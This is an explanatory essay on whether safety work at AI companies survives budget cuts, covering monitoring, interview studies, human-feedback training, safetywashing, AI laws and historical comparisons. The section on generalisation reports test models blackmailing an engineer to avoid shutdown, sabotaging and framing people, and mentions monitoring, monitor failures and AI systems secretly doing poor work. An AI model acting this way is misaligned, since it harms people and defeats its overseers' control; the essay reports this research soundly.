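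The testing seems to have remained serious. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of whether a model can write attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI then built its own version because it was concerned that Astra might have seen the public material in training.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. It has a stronger claim on compute than Superalignment had, because the new rules don't allow OpenAI to run those models without it.

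### What staff say about working with product teams

Astra's abilities were alarming enough to get executives' attention. Most disputes between safety staff and product teams are over smaller matters, and the best evidence about these disputes comes from interviews.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it outside their official jobs. One said that when colleagues heard about a problem, they wondered, "Whose job is this?" Staff embedded in product teams often had to report their results as clicks, new users or lost customers, which might have nothing to do with the harm they had prevented.

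*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin et al., 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Most of the ethics staff's coworkers were friendly and said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and they resisted advice that might delay a launch. Product teams often asked for ethics advice only after they had trained a model, when changing it was difficult. Engineers wanted to know what score, such as 80% or 85%, would make their model fair, but often there was no agreed answer.

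Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they depended on knowing which managers and engineers would listen to them. Reorganisations were frequent, and each one disrupted those relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what his team had already tried. Closing a team can therefore weaken the work even if everyone on it stays at the company.

Neither group of interviewees was a random sample. Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they show how responsible AI work can fail in a company where hardly anybody opposes it. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology firms. Six replied,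 and only one had heard of an ethics team at their company.

Making product teams responsible for safety without giving them specialists can fail too. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a 2023 field study at one technology organisation, in which researchers sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions and interviewed five people. They had planned to improve the organisation's checklists and templates, but concluded that developers' reluctance to engage with them was the more urgent problem.

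More recent research is somewhat more encouraging. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, companies usually tested for bias only because an employee pushed for it or the press had reported a problem. Since 2023, many staff have described regular in-house procedures, and some said that good documentation counts towards their performance targets.

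Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Teams were especially short of design, policy and user-facing staff, whose jobs were often insecure. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so most of them know the industry from the inside. The evidence for improvement is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies, because most relied on interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

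### Should safety staff work inside product teams?

The main argument for embedding is that specialists can influence a product while its design is still easy to change. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that their advice worked best at that stage. A central team may also be too small for the job. A director at a large technology company told the researchers that small teams could not "keep on auditing the entirety of products". His concern was reasonable, but he had never consulted his company's fairness team. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

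Embedding also puts specialists beside the people who can fix a fault, but this helps only if they have some influence over the team's manager. Several of Ali's interviewees mentioned a feature whose ethical problem had only one good solution, not using AI for it. That is hard advice to give a manager whose success depends on launching the feature. When Rakova and colleagues held a workshop on these problems, several groups proposed a right to veto an AI system without being overruled.

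The other main objection is that nobody may be looking at the company's risks as a whole. According to Axios, OpenAI said the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It had not applied the same protection to all its internal tests. Each group can do its own job well and still leave a gap like this. But Preparedness still existed at the time of the break-in, so having a central team does not guarantee that anyone will notice such a gap.

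A company can combine the two arrangements. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies research on disasters in other industries to AI, reports that organisations with strong safety cultures spread responsibility for safety widely but make it clear who is accountable for each decision. Microsoft's remaining system has both embedded staff and a central office that must review high-risk uses. OpenAI's new monitoring spreads responsibility, but its announcement is less clear about accountability because it does not say which of the three teams decides if they disagree about an alarm.

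### What survives embedding and what lapses

Product teams are most likely to continue specific tasks that somebody must finish before a model can be trained or released, such as tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring and documentation. Managers can easily tell whether anyone has done them.

Work without a deadline or an obvious customer tends to lapse. Microsoft's ethics and society team imagined how a product could hurt people who don't use it. Embedded staff have little time for that, and even less to study how governments should regulate their employer. Research on future AI is also vulnerable, although some of the Superalignment team's research continued because a competitor wanted the researchers.

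Deng and colleagues found that companies test for bias more regularly than they used to, while Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish less research on it. Both findings can be true if product teams run established tests but few people have time to invent new ones. Generative AI requires new tests because a chatbot can give endless different answers, and it is often unclear whom they might treat unfairly. Staff in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed struggled to say what a fair answer would be.

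## Does safety research last longer when it improves the product?

Researchers whose safety work makes a model easier to sell do not need a sympathetic executive to defend their budget, because cutting it would make the product worse. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as a safety technique and became a standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot.

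### How human feedback became part of the product

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer the way a programmer can define a win in chess. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices instead. They showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games, asked which showed better behaviour, and trained the system to do more of what people chose.

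For a language model, the method has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, and people compare them and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely it thinks a person is to prefer answer A to answer B.
3. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

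The usual formula for the second step is:

probability that a person prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if A is two points ahead. When people choose the answer with the lower score, training moves the scores towards their choice.

In the third step, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward model only imitates human judgement, so without the penalty the main model could learn to write strange text that scores well but people would dislike.

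OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of a text, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions. To make InstructGPT, the researchers first trained GPT-3 on answers people had written, then followed the three steps. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

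A model more than 130 times smaller is much cheaper to run, so the result had obvious commercial value. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for customers who built software on its models, and used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

The method also outlasted its early backers at OpenAI. The three OpenAI researchers who co-wrote the 2017 paper had left by the time the company published InstructGPT. The work still had a sponsor in Leike, who had moved to OpenAI from DeepMind, but OpenAI continued to train models with human feedback after he resigned and the company closed Superalignment.

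Developers have changed their training methods since then. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so companies also use AI models to judge answers against written principles. At Anthropic, human feedback on chats is now only part of the training. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the company also trains its model Claude on documents about Claude's constitution (a statement of how Claude should act and why), on examples of good answers to difficult questions, and through reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks.

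Research on learning from human feedback is only one example, and it is famous because it succeeded. If product value generally protects safety research, we would also expect companies to do more research on the safety topics that help their products most.

### Do companies study what helps them sell?

Delaney and colleagues sorted their 80 company safety papers by topic and judged how much each kind of research would make a company's AI systems more useful.

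| Topic | Papers | Expected value for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Large, and often quick |
| Understanding a model's internal workings | 19 | Indirect, but possibly large |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or aims | 9 | Some lessons for making models more capable |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Possibly negative, since limits could make models less capable |
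| Honesty | 3 | Large |
| New kinds of AI that are safe by design | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little |
| Building deliberately misaligned models to study | 1 | Little |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Growing as companies release more agents |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, except that it may allow their release |

The largest topic has the clearest commercial benefit, and most topics with little commercial benefit have very few papers. Honesty is an exception, with few papers even though customers would value a model that never made things up. Delaney and colleagues noted that companies might keep such research secret because publishing it would also help competitors. Their search missed some of Google DeepMind's work on how AI systems cooperate.

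Research on models' internal workings fits this pattern less well, because customers rarely see its results. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of those papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's values and history might explain this better than general commercial incentives do. Good work in this area also impresses technical experts, which helps with hiring.

The same three researchers counted the papers and judged the topics' usefulness, so the match between the two is only suggestive. Their forecasts are a better test. In 2024 they expected companies to do more research on controlling misaligned models if outsiders showed that it was promising. By mid-2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed a method for testing defences against AI systems that secretly do poor work on alignment research, and a collection of examples that the systems monitoring AI models fail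 to catch. That fits the forecast, at least for one company. This research may also have become more commercially valuable, because a company that sells agents needs a way to limit the damage if the agents misbehave.

Delaney and colleagues expected research on models deliberately made misaligned, safety by design and interactions between AI systems to remain neglected. The categories on Anthropic's *Research* page are too broad to test this, but they show that the company publishes on more than product improvement. The page lists 50 posts from the alignment team, 35 on models' internal workings and 30 on AI's effects on people.

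The 2025 survey by Strauss and colleagues also allows a comparison with universities. In the counts below, each paper is divided among institutions according to their share of its authors.

| Subject | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
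| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Medical settings | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |

Compared with universities, companies devoted twice the share of their generative AI papers to accuracy but only about a third of the share to misinformation. Paying customers notice when a model gets a fact wrong, while spam and disinformation mostly hurt other people. This is what one would expect if companies were paying for research to improve their products.

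The numbers are small, however, and come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. Companies may also prefer not to publish research on how people misuse their products. Medicine fits the pattern less well, since hospitals are potential customers. But universities often have medical schools, so they have their own reasons to study it.

Responsible AI research has had a weaker connection to products. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations. It found that most AI companies did little or no research on AI's ethical, social and legal effects, and that industry's research on them covered a narrow range of topics. Companies' patents rarely built on the responsible AI literature, which suggests that little of it was reaching their products.

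Patents do not reflect all of the influence, though. The Ethical AI team's model cards and its change to Gmail would probably not appear in a patent. Both improved Google's products, but that did not protect the team's leaders when they criticised a more valuable product.

### When a better model looks like a safer one

The main objection to relying on product value is that customers pay for what they notice. They may not notice a danger that has not yet hurt them, or one that affects other people. A company can also improve its model in ways that customers like, then call the improvement safety.

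In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how easily progress in safety can be confused with gains in general ability. They gave 26 chat models a dozen ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, including mathematics and medical questions, and combined the results into one score for general ability. This score captured 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on ability also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

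| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is morally wrong | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving the kind of answers people prefer, as judged by an AI model | 79% |
| Winning users' votes against another chatbot | 62% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Resisting tricks that people have written to get around a model's safeguards | −31% |
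| Not repeating a user's opinion to please them | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams meant to measure nearly the same thing. Scores on about half the safety tests they studied correlated strongly with general ability. A company could therefore raise its scores on these tests just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

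They gave the example of Google DeepMind, which had reported its score on part of a bias test as a measure of safety. That part checks whether a model can answer a question when the text contains the answer. The test's designers included it for comparison with the ambiguous questions, where a biased model falls back on stereotypes.

Ren and colleagues collected arguments on both sides of the debate, including the claim that alignment has come to mean "business alignment". On this view, developers have reduced human values to preferences about tasks such as summarising documents and completing code. The high correlations for the two tests of what people prefer give this claim some support.

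But a high correlation does not mean that extra training was useless. All 26 models had already been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so the comparison cannot show how they would have done without that training. InstructGPT is better evidence, because raters preferred it to a much larger model that had not been trained this way. Human feedback therefore produced a gain that size alone had not, though the raters' preference does not show how much of that gain was in safety.

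A safety test can measure something important even when more capable models score better on it. For example, a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer for someone who relies on it. But Ren and colleagues argue that a problem which disappears as models improve needs little safety funding, and they would rather fund work on problems that remain or get worse.

Product value is least reliable as a reason to fund safety research when customers don't notice the problem or even like it. Hardly any customer would notice if a chatbot knew less about biological weapons, and some people enjoy hearing that they are right. Training on human feedback could make flattery worse if the people comparing answers prefer the ones that agree with them. Strauss and colleagues found only six company papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, and none from companies or universities on addiction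 to chatbots or relationships with them.

The models that Ren and colleagues tested are old now, and the correlations may have changed. But the gap between what people will pay for and what makes AI safe does not depend on the exact figures. Companies also do not ignore every danger that customers overlook, since they test for dangerous abilities.

### Do today's methods carry over to stronger models?

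Supporters of product-driven safety research can reasonably reply that a company learning to make its current model behave may also learn how to align later ones, even if it is only thinking about the next release. For this to work, good behaviour must carry over to situations that the training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models.

They were trying to fix a problem that Anthropic had found in tests with fictional scenarios. Models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly when a test gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. One model, for instance, would blackmail an engineer after reading that he was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

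Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its training on harmful requests consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. That training had worked well for models that mostly talked to people, but it did not fully carry over to agents, the company's next kind of product.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system resisting the temptation to misbehave in situations similar to the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI system's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

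The researchers then tried examples that were less like the tests. In these, a person, not the AI system, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The new examples worked as well as the best of the earlier datasets with only one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely.

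In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate test, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results support the reply, because training on one kind of situation improved behaviour in a very different one. They also show how test scores could mislead a company. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. A company that cared only about its published scores might have stopped at Sonnet 4.5.

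The examples of good behaviour that a company uses to improve its product do not by themselves determine how the model will behave elsewhere, which is another reason for caution. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described a different set of intended values for each, then gave both the same alignment training. The models still generalised to different values.

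Some evidence also suggests that fixes carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The fixes largely preserved the models' general ability and did not rely on a bigger model, so they are harder to criticize as safetywashing.

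If AI agents can do this work cheaply, it will need less protection from budget cuts. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public tests. They contrast these with scalable oversight, one of Superalignment's subjects, where a human judge may miss the AI agent's mistakes.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, was less optimistic about current practice. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results from May came from carefully chosen training material and a limited set of tests, so the two findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had also warned that they had mainly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that their methods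 would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewarded cheating.

Nobody knows how long the methods will keep working as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. According to the essay *Returning to ARC*, even people who are optimistic about monitoring AI systems and training them not to seize control typically expect these techniques to fail eventually, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if somebody points it out. Customers might see nothing wrong before then, so sales would give a company little reason to prepare.

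Research for that later stage competes with more urgent work even inside safety teams. Lindsey's team used to focus on a long-term project to understand AI models completely. Over the past year, it has given more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

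Both teams gave safety reasons for the change, and neither presented it as a way to increase sales. Lindsey wrote that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor, and that investigators needed help explaining recent incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. But the change moved researchers towards problems with models that companies already have. Much of that work would also help a company sell its models, so its survival would not show whether the company was funding it for safety or for sales.

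## Do laws and liability keep safety work funded?

Customers rarely pay for protection from dangers they don't notice, but a law can make a company provide it anyway. Without a law, a company that stops testing its models for dangerous abilities saves the testers' salaries and compute. If the tests are a legal condition of selling the model, the same cut also risks a fine or the loss of a market. It then saves money only if:

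cost of the work > chance of getting caught × (fine + lost sales)

A legal duty therefore protects a budget only if the penalty is large, enforcement is likely and the law covers the work in question.

### What the AI laws require

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of a similar law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

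These developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they will do if it is. SB 53 also requires them to follow that framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But each company writes its own, so the law requires only as much testing as the company promises. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach".

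The European Union's AI Act requires more. Under *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers of the most advanced models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice explains in detail how to do this. The code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported that Google and OpenAI had agreed to the code and Meta had refused.

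| Law | Start | Publish | Test | Report | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework, and a report with each new model | As the company's framework promises | Serious incidents within 15 days | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | Within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 | Much the same | Much the same | Within 72 hours | Annual independent audit |
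| EU AI Act and code | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Under the code, summaries where needed to limit risk | Required by the act | Under the code, first report within 2 to 15 days | Under the code, outside experts test models, with exceptions |

None of these laws requires a company to look for better safety methods or to keep a named safety team. The European code comes closest. Its text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and compute. Model testers need relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' experience, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. That would rule out the kind of rushed testing that the *Financial Times* reported at OpenAI in April 2025, if the report was right.

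The code also requires "state-of-the-art" tests, so a company needs staff who can follow the research. According to Cohen and Levinthal's theory, this gives the company a reason to do some research of its own. But the company can use methods that others invented, and the code only encourages it to advance the field.

Companies can comply with the code's rules on responsibility by assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. OpenAI moved away from this separation in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under a vice president for research and safety. This does not show that OpenAI breached the code, because the code allows other arrangements and another executive may monitor risk.

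The American laws would have done little for the teams that Google and Microsoft reorganised or closed. These laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Biased face recognition and the imitation of living artists fall far short of that. The European code mentions discriminatory bias as a possible source of large-scale risk, but the four risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

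### What does breaking them cost?

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or order it to withdraw a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

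Consider a company with revenue of $20 billion, of which $3 billion comes from the EU, that could save $50 million a year by dropping its tests for dangerous abilities:

- In California, five violations would cost it at most $5 million. Even if it were certain to pay, it would save $45 million.
- In the EU, the largest possible fine would be $600 million. A chance of more than about 8% of paying it would wipe out the saving.
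- If the company also lost a year's European sales, the total cost would be $3.6 billion, and a chance of 1.4% would be enough.

California's fines alone are therefore a weak reason for a large company to keep an expensive team, but a better reason to publish the required documents, which cost little once the tests are done. A public lawsuit by the state could also drive away customers, which the example doesn't count.

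The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers only the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not the quality of its safety work. Illinois has a similar rule, with a penalty of $1,000 a day.

California also makes it harder to punish individual safety staff. Its law protects employees whose job covers the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR,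 the nonprofit at the centre of OpenAI's firings in October 2026, and it doesn't stop a company from closing a team for other reasons.

### Compliance offices after the Civil Rights Act

The AI laws are too new to show whether the offices they encourage will last, but American civil rights law provides an older case for comparison. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded.

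Edelman used a national survey of 346 organisations to find when each had created an office or written rules for equal opportunity. She then used event-history analysis to estimate how likely an organisation that had not yet taken one of these steps was to take it in a given year, and which characteristics made that more likely. This method let her include organisations that never created an office. Organisations closest to government tended to act sooner, as did those with personnel departments, whose staff followed the law and one another's practices.

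Edelman argued that the law encouraged visible symbols of compliance because its terms were vague, it emphasised procedures over results, and its enforcement was weak. An office showed judges, officials and employees that the employer was making an effort, whether or not it changed whom it hired or promoted. Employers thus helped decide what compliance meant. But the offices' staff could come to believe in the law's aims and press for them from inside, so she did not conclude that the offices were useless.

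Her data show when offices appeared, but not how much they spent or whether discrimination fell. Erin Kelly and Frank Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (1998) describes how equal opportunity specialists kept many of their programmes going after the Reagan administration reduced enforcement in the 1980s, by presenting them as good for business. A legal duty can therefore create a profession that survives weaker enforcement, although these specialists had to change how they justified their work and, in part, the work itself.

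Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training and rating managers on diversity did the least to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Making particular people or committees responsible for progress produced the broadest gains. So an office created to satisfy the law can have an effect if someone in it is responsible for results.

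SB 53 has at least two of the features that worried Edelman. It lets companies define their own danger thresholds, and much of it concerns documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft written for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. Such a template makes good practice easier to copy, but it would also help a company produce a respectable document while doing little of what it describes.

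Illinois is trying to prevent this with audits, which the law firm Cooley (2026) describes as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage requires auditors to assess whether the company has given senior staff responsibility for its controls and the power to carry them out. The company chooses and pays its auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. But the law forbids making the payment depend on the result, and it forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other.

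### When research becomes evidence

The threat of a lawsuit can also make a company do less research. A study that finds harm may help the company fix its product, but it is also evidence that the company knew about the harm. If the company ignored a serious danger and the study comes out in a lawsuit, a jury may award extra damages.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has had its own research used against it in court. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal studies leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure applied only to girls who already had such issues, and that girls struggling with most other problems said Instagram helped more than it hurt. In October 2023 dozens of American states sued the company, citing its internal research as evidence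 that it had misled the public.

In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to court filings that Reuters reported on in November 2025, people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta then ended the project. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have affected their answers, but a company that wanted to know the truth could have designed a better study.

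Lawyers can also shape a study before it is finished. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not withhold certain messages as confidential legal advice, because its lawyers had told researchers to remove or limit findings about harm to teenagers. Meta called the discussions routine and denied that it had deleted any findings. The dispute resembles the one over edits by Google's lawyers to Nicholas Carlini's paper.

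A company that avoids obvious safety tests can still lose a lawsuit, because courts often consider what a careful company should have known as well as what it did know. Writing down findings is riskiest when no reasonable outsider would have expected the company to do the research, so an original study of whether a product makes people lonely is harder to defend than a standard safety test.

The new AI laws partly reduce the risk companies take when they report problems. In California, incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models are exempt from public-records requests. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But under either rule, a plaintiff might still obtain the company's underlying research.

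California exempts one kind of research from the reporting duty. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Researchers can therefore build and study deceptive models without having to tell the state every time a model deceives them in such a test.

### Exxon's carbon dioxide research

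The oil company Exxon paid for climate research partly because it expected regulation. In 1977 one of its scientists, James Black, warned senior managers that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. In 1979 Exxon fitted a tanker, the *Esso Atlantic*, with instruments that measured carbon dioxide in the air and sea along its route. It wanted to know how much of the gas the oceans were absorbing, which was one of the main uncertainties in predicting warming.

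In a November 1979 memo, Exxon researcher Henry Shaw recommended an aggressive "defensive program" of climate research because "there is a good probability that legislation affecting our business will be passed". He had argued in an earlier memo that Exxon needed a credible scientific team that could bring the company bad news. Exxon therefore had reason to want good research, because a team that produced only convenient answers would have had little credibility with officials and would have left managers unprepared.

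*Exxon's Own Research Confirmed Fossil Fuels' Role in Global Warming Decades Ago* (2015), by Neela Banerjee, Lisa Song and David Hasemyer, reports that Exxon budgeted more than $1 million over three years for the tanker project. Exxon's research division spent about $300 million a year, so the project took roughly 0.1% of its budget. Exxon ended the measurements in 1982 and switched to computer climate modeling, which was cheaper.

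Exxon had several possible reasons to cut back:

- Oil prices were falling, and Exxon was reducing its spending on research generally.
- Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, was much less likely than his predecessor to regulate fossil fuels.
- Models could address the question managers cared about most, how much the planet would warm, and universities and government laboratories were also studying the oceans.
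- The research was pointing towards limits on Exxon's main product.

The fourth explanation fits the early cuts least well, because Exxon's scientists kept publishing and their models broadly agreed with outside researchers'. The first two are hard to separate, because the price of oil and the threat of regulation fell at almost the same time. A project this small would hardly have strained Exxon's finances. But managers cutting a whole division often drop whatever seems least urgent, and research on future regulation seems less urgent when regulation looks further away.

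When regulation became a serious prospect again at the end of the 1980s, Exxon joined the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed mandatory emissions cuts, rather than returning to large-scale measurement. It later paid for advertisements that stressed how uncertain climate science was. The prospect of regulation can therefore lead a company to fund either research or lobbying, depending on which it thinks will serve it better.

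The research also became evidence decades later. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023) that 63% to 83% of the projections ExxonMobil's scientists reported from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. American states and cities have cited the company's early work in lawsuits accusing it of deceiving the public. ExxonMobil denies this and says critics quote its documents selectively. Whoever is right, a company lawyer who studied the case might advise against paying for a similar project.

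### Tests, documents and open questions

Legal duties probably protect testing and documentation better than open-ended research. An official can check whether a company published a report or ran a test, but it is hard to write a rule that requires a company to discover something. Companies can also comply using existing methods, while new research costs more and may produce findings that hurt them in court.

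The European code is a partial exception. It requires companies to do "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour, beyond a fixed list of tests, and to estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger. This gives companies a reason to look beyond the next release. But the duties cover only a company's own models, so they would not have required OpenAI to fund most of Superalignment's work or Miles Brundage's research on how governments should regulate AI.

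The record so far supports this only weakly. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team and reportedly closed its Preparedness team. OpenAI still tested its Astra model under the Preparedness Framework after the reported closure, which is consistent with the law protecting the tests but not the team. But OpenAI had adopted that framework two years before the law took effect, so it might have run the tests without the law. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also survived the 2023 cuts before the European duties applied.

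By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for 11 months, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models four months earlier. The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) finds it hard to predict how the Commission will use its stronger powers. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit, because officials need to be able to tell a serious assessment from one that is only well written.

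## Do reputation and hiring keep safety teams funded?

Customers and the public are even less able than officials to tell a serious safety programme from one that is only well described. They may still reward a company for having a safety team by trusting it or buying its products. Researchers reward it by taking a job there. The public and researchers know different things, so reputation and hiring are separate motives, though people often treat them as one. The public learned about Superalignment's compute from an announcement, while the team's members could see how many chips they actually had. The motives can also conflict, because a paper criticising the company's own product may attract researchers but embarrass the people who sell it, as Google found in 2020.

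### Goodwill comes first and the bills come later

A company gets much of the goodwill for a safety team when it announces the team, but it pays for salaries and compute every year after that. Suppose the announcement is worth $30 million in goodwill and the team costs $20 million a year. If the company uses the team's findings and gains $15 million a year from them, the team's net cost is $5 million a year. If it ignores most of the findings and gains only $2 million a year, the net cost is $18 million.

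| Company | Profit if it can close the team after a year | Profit if it must pay for four years |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the findings | $25 million | $10 million |
| Ignores most of them | $12 million | Loss of $42 million |

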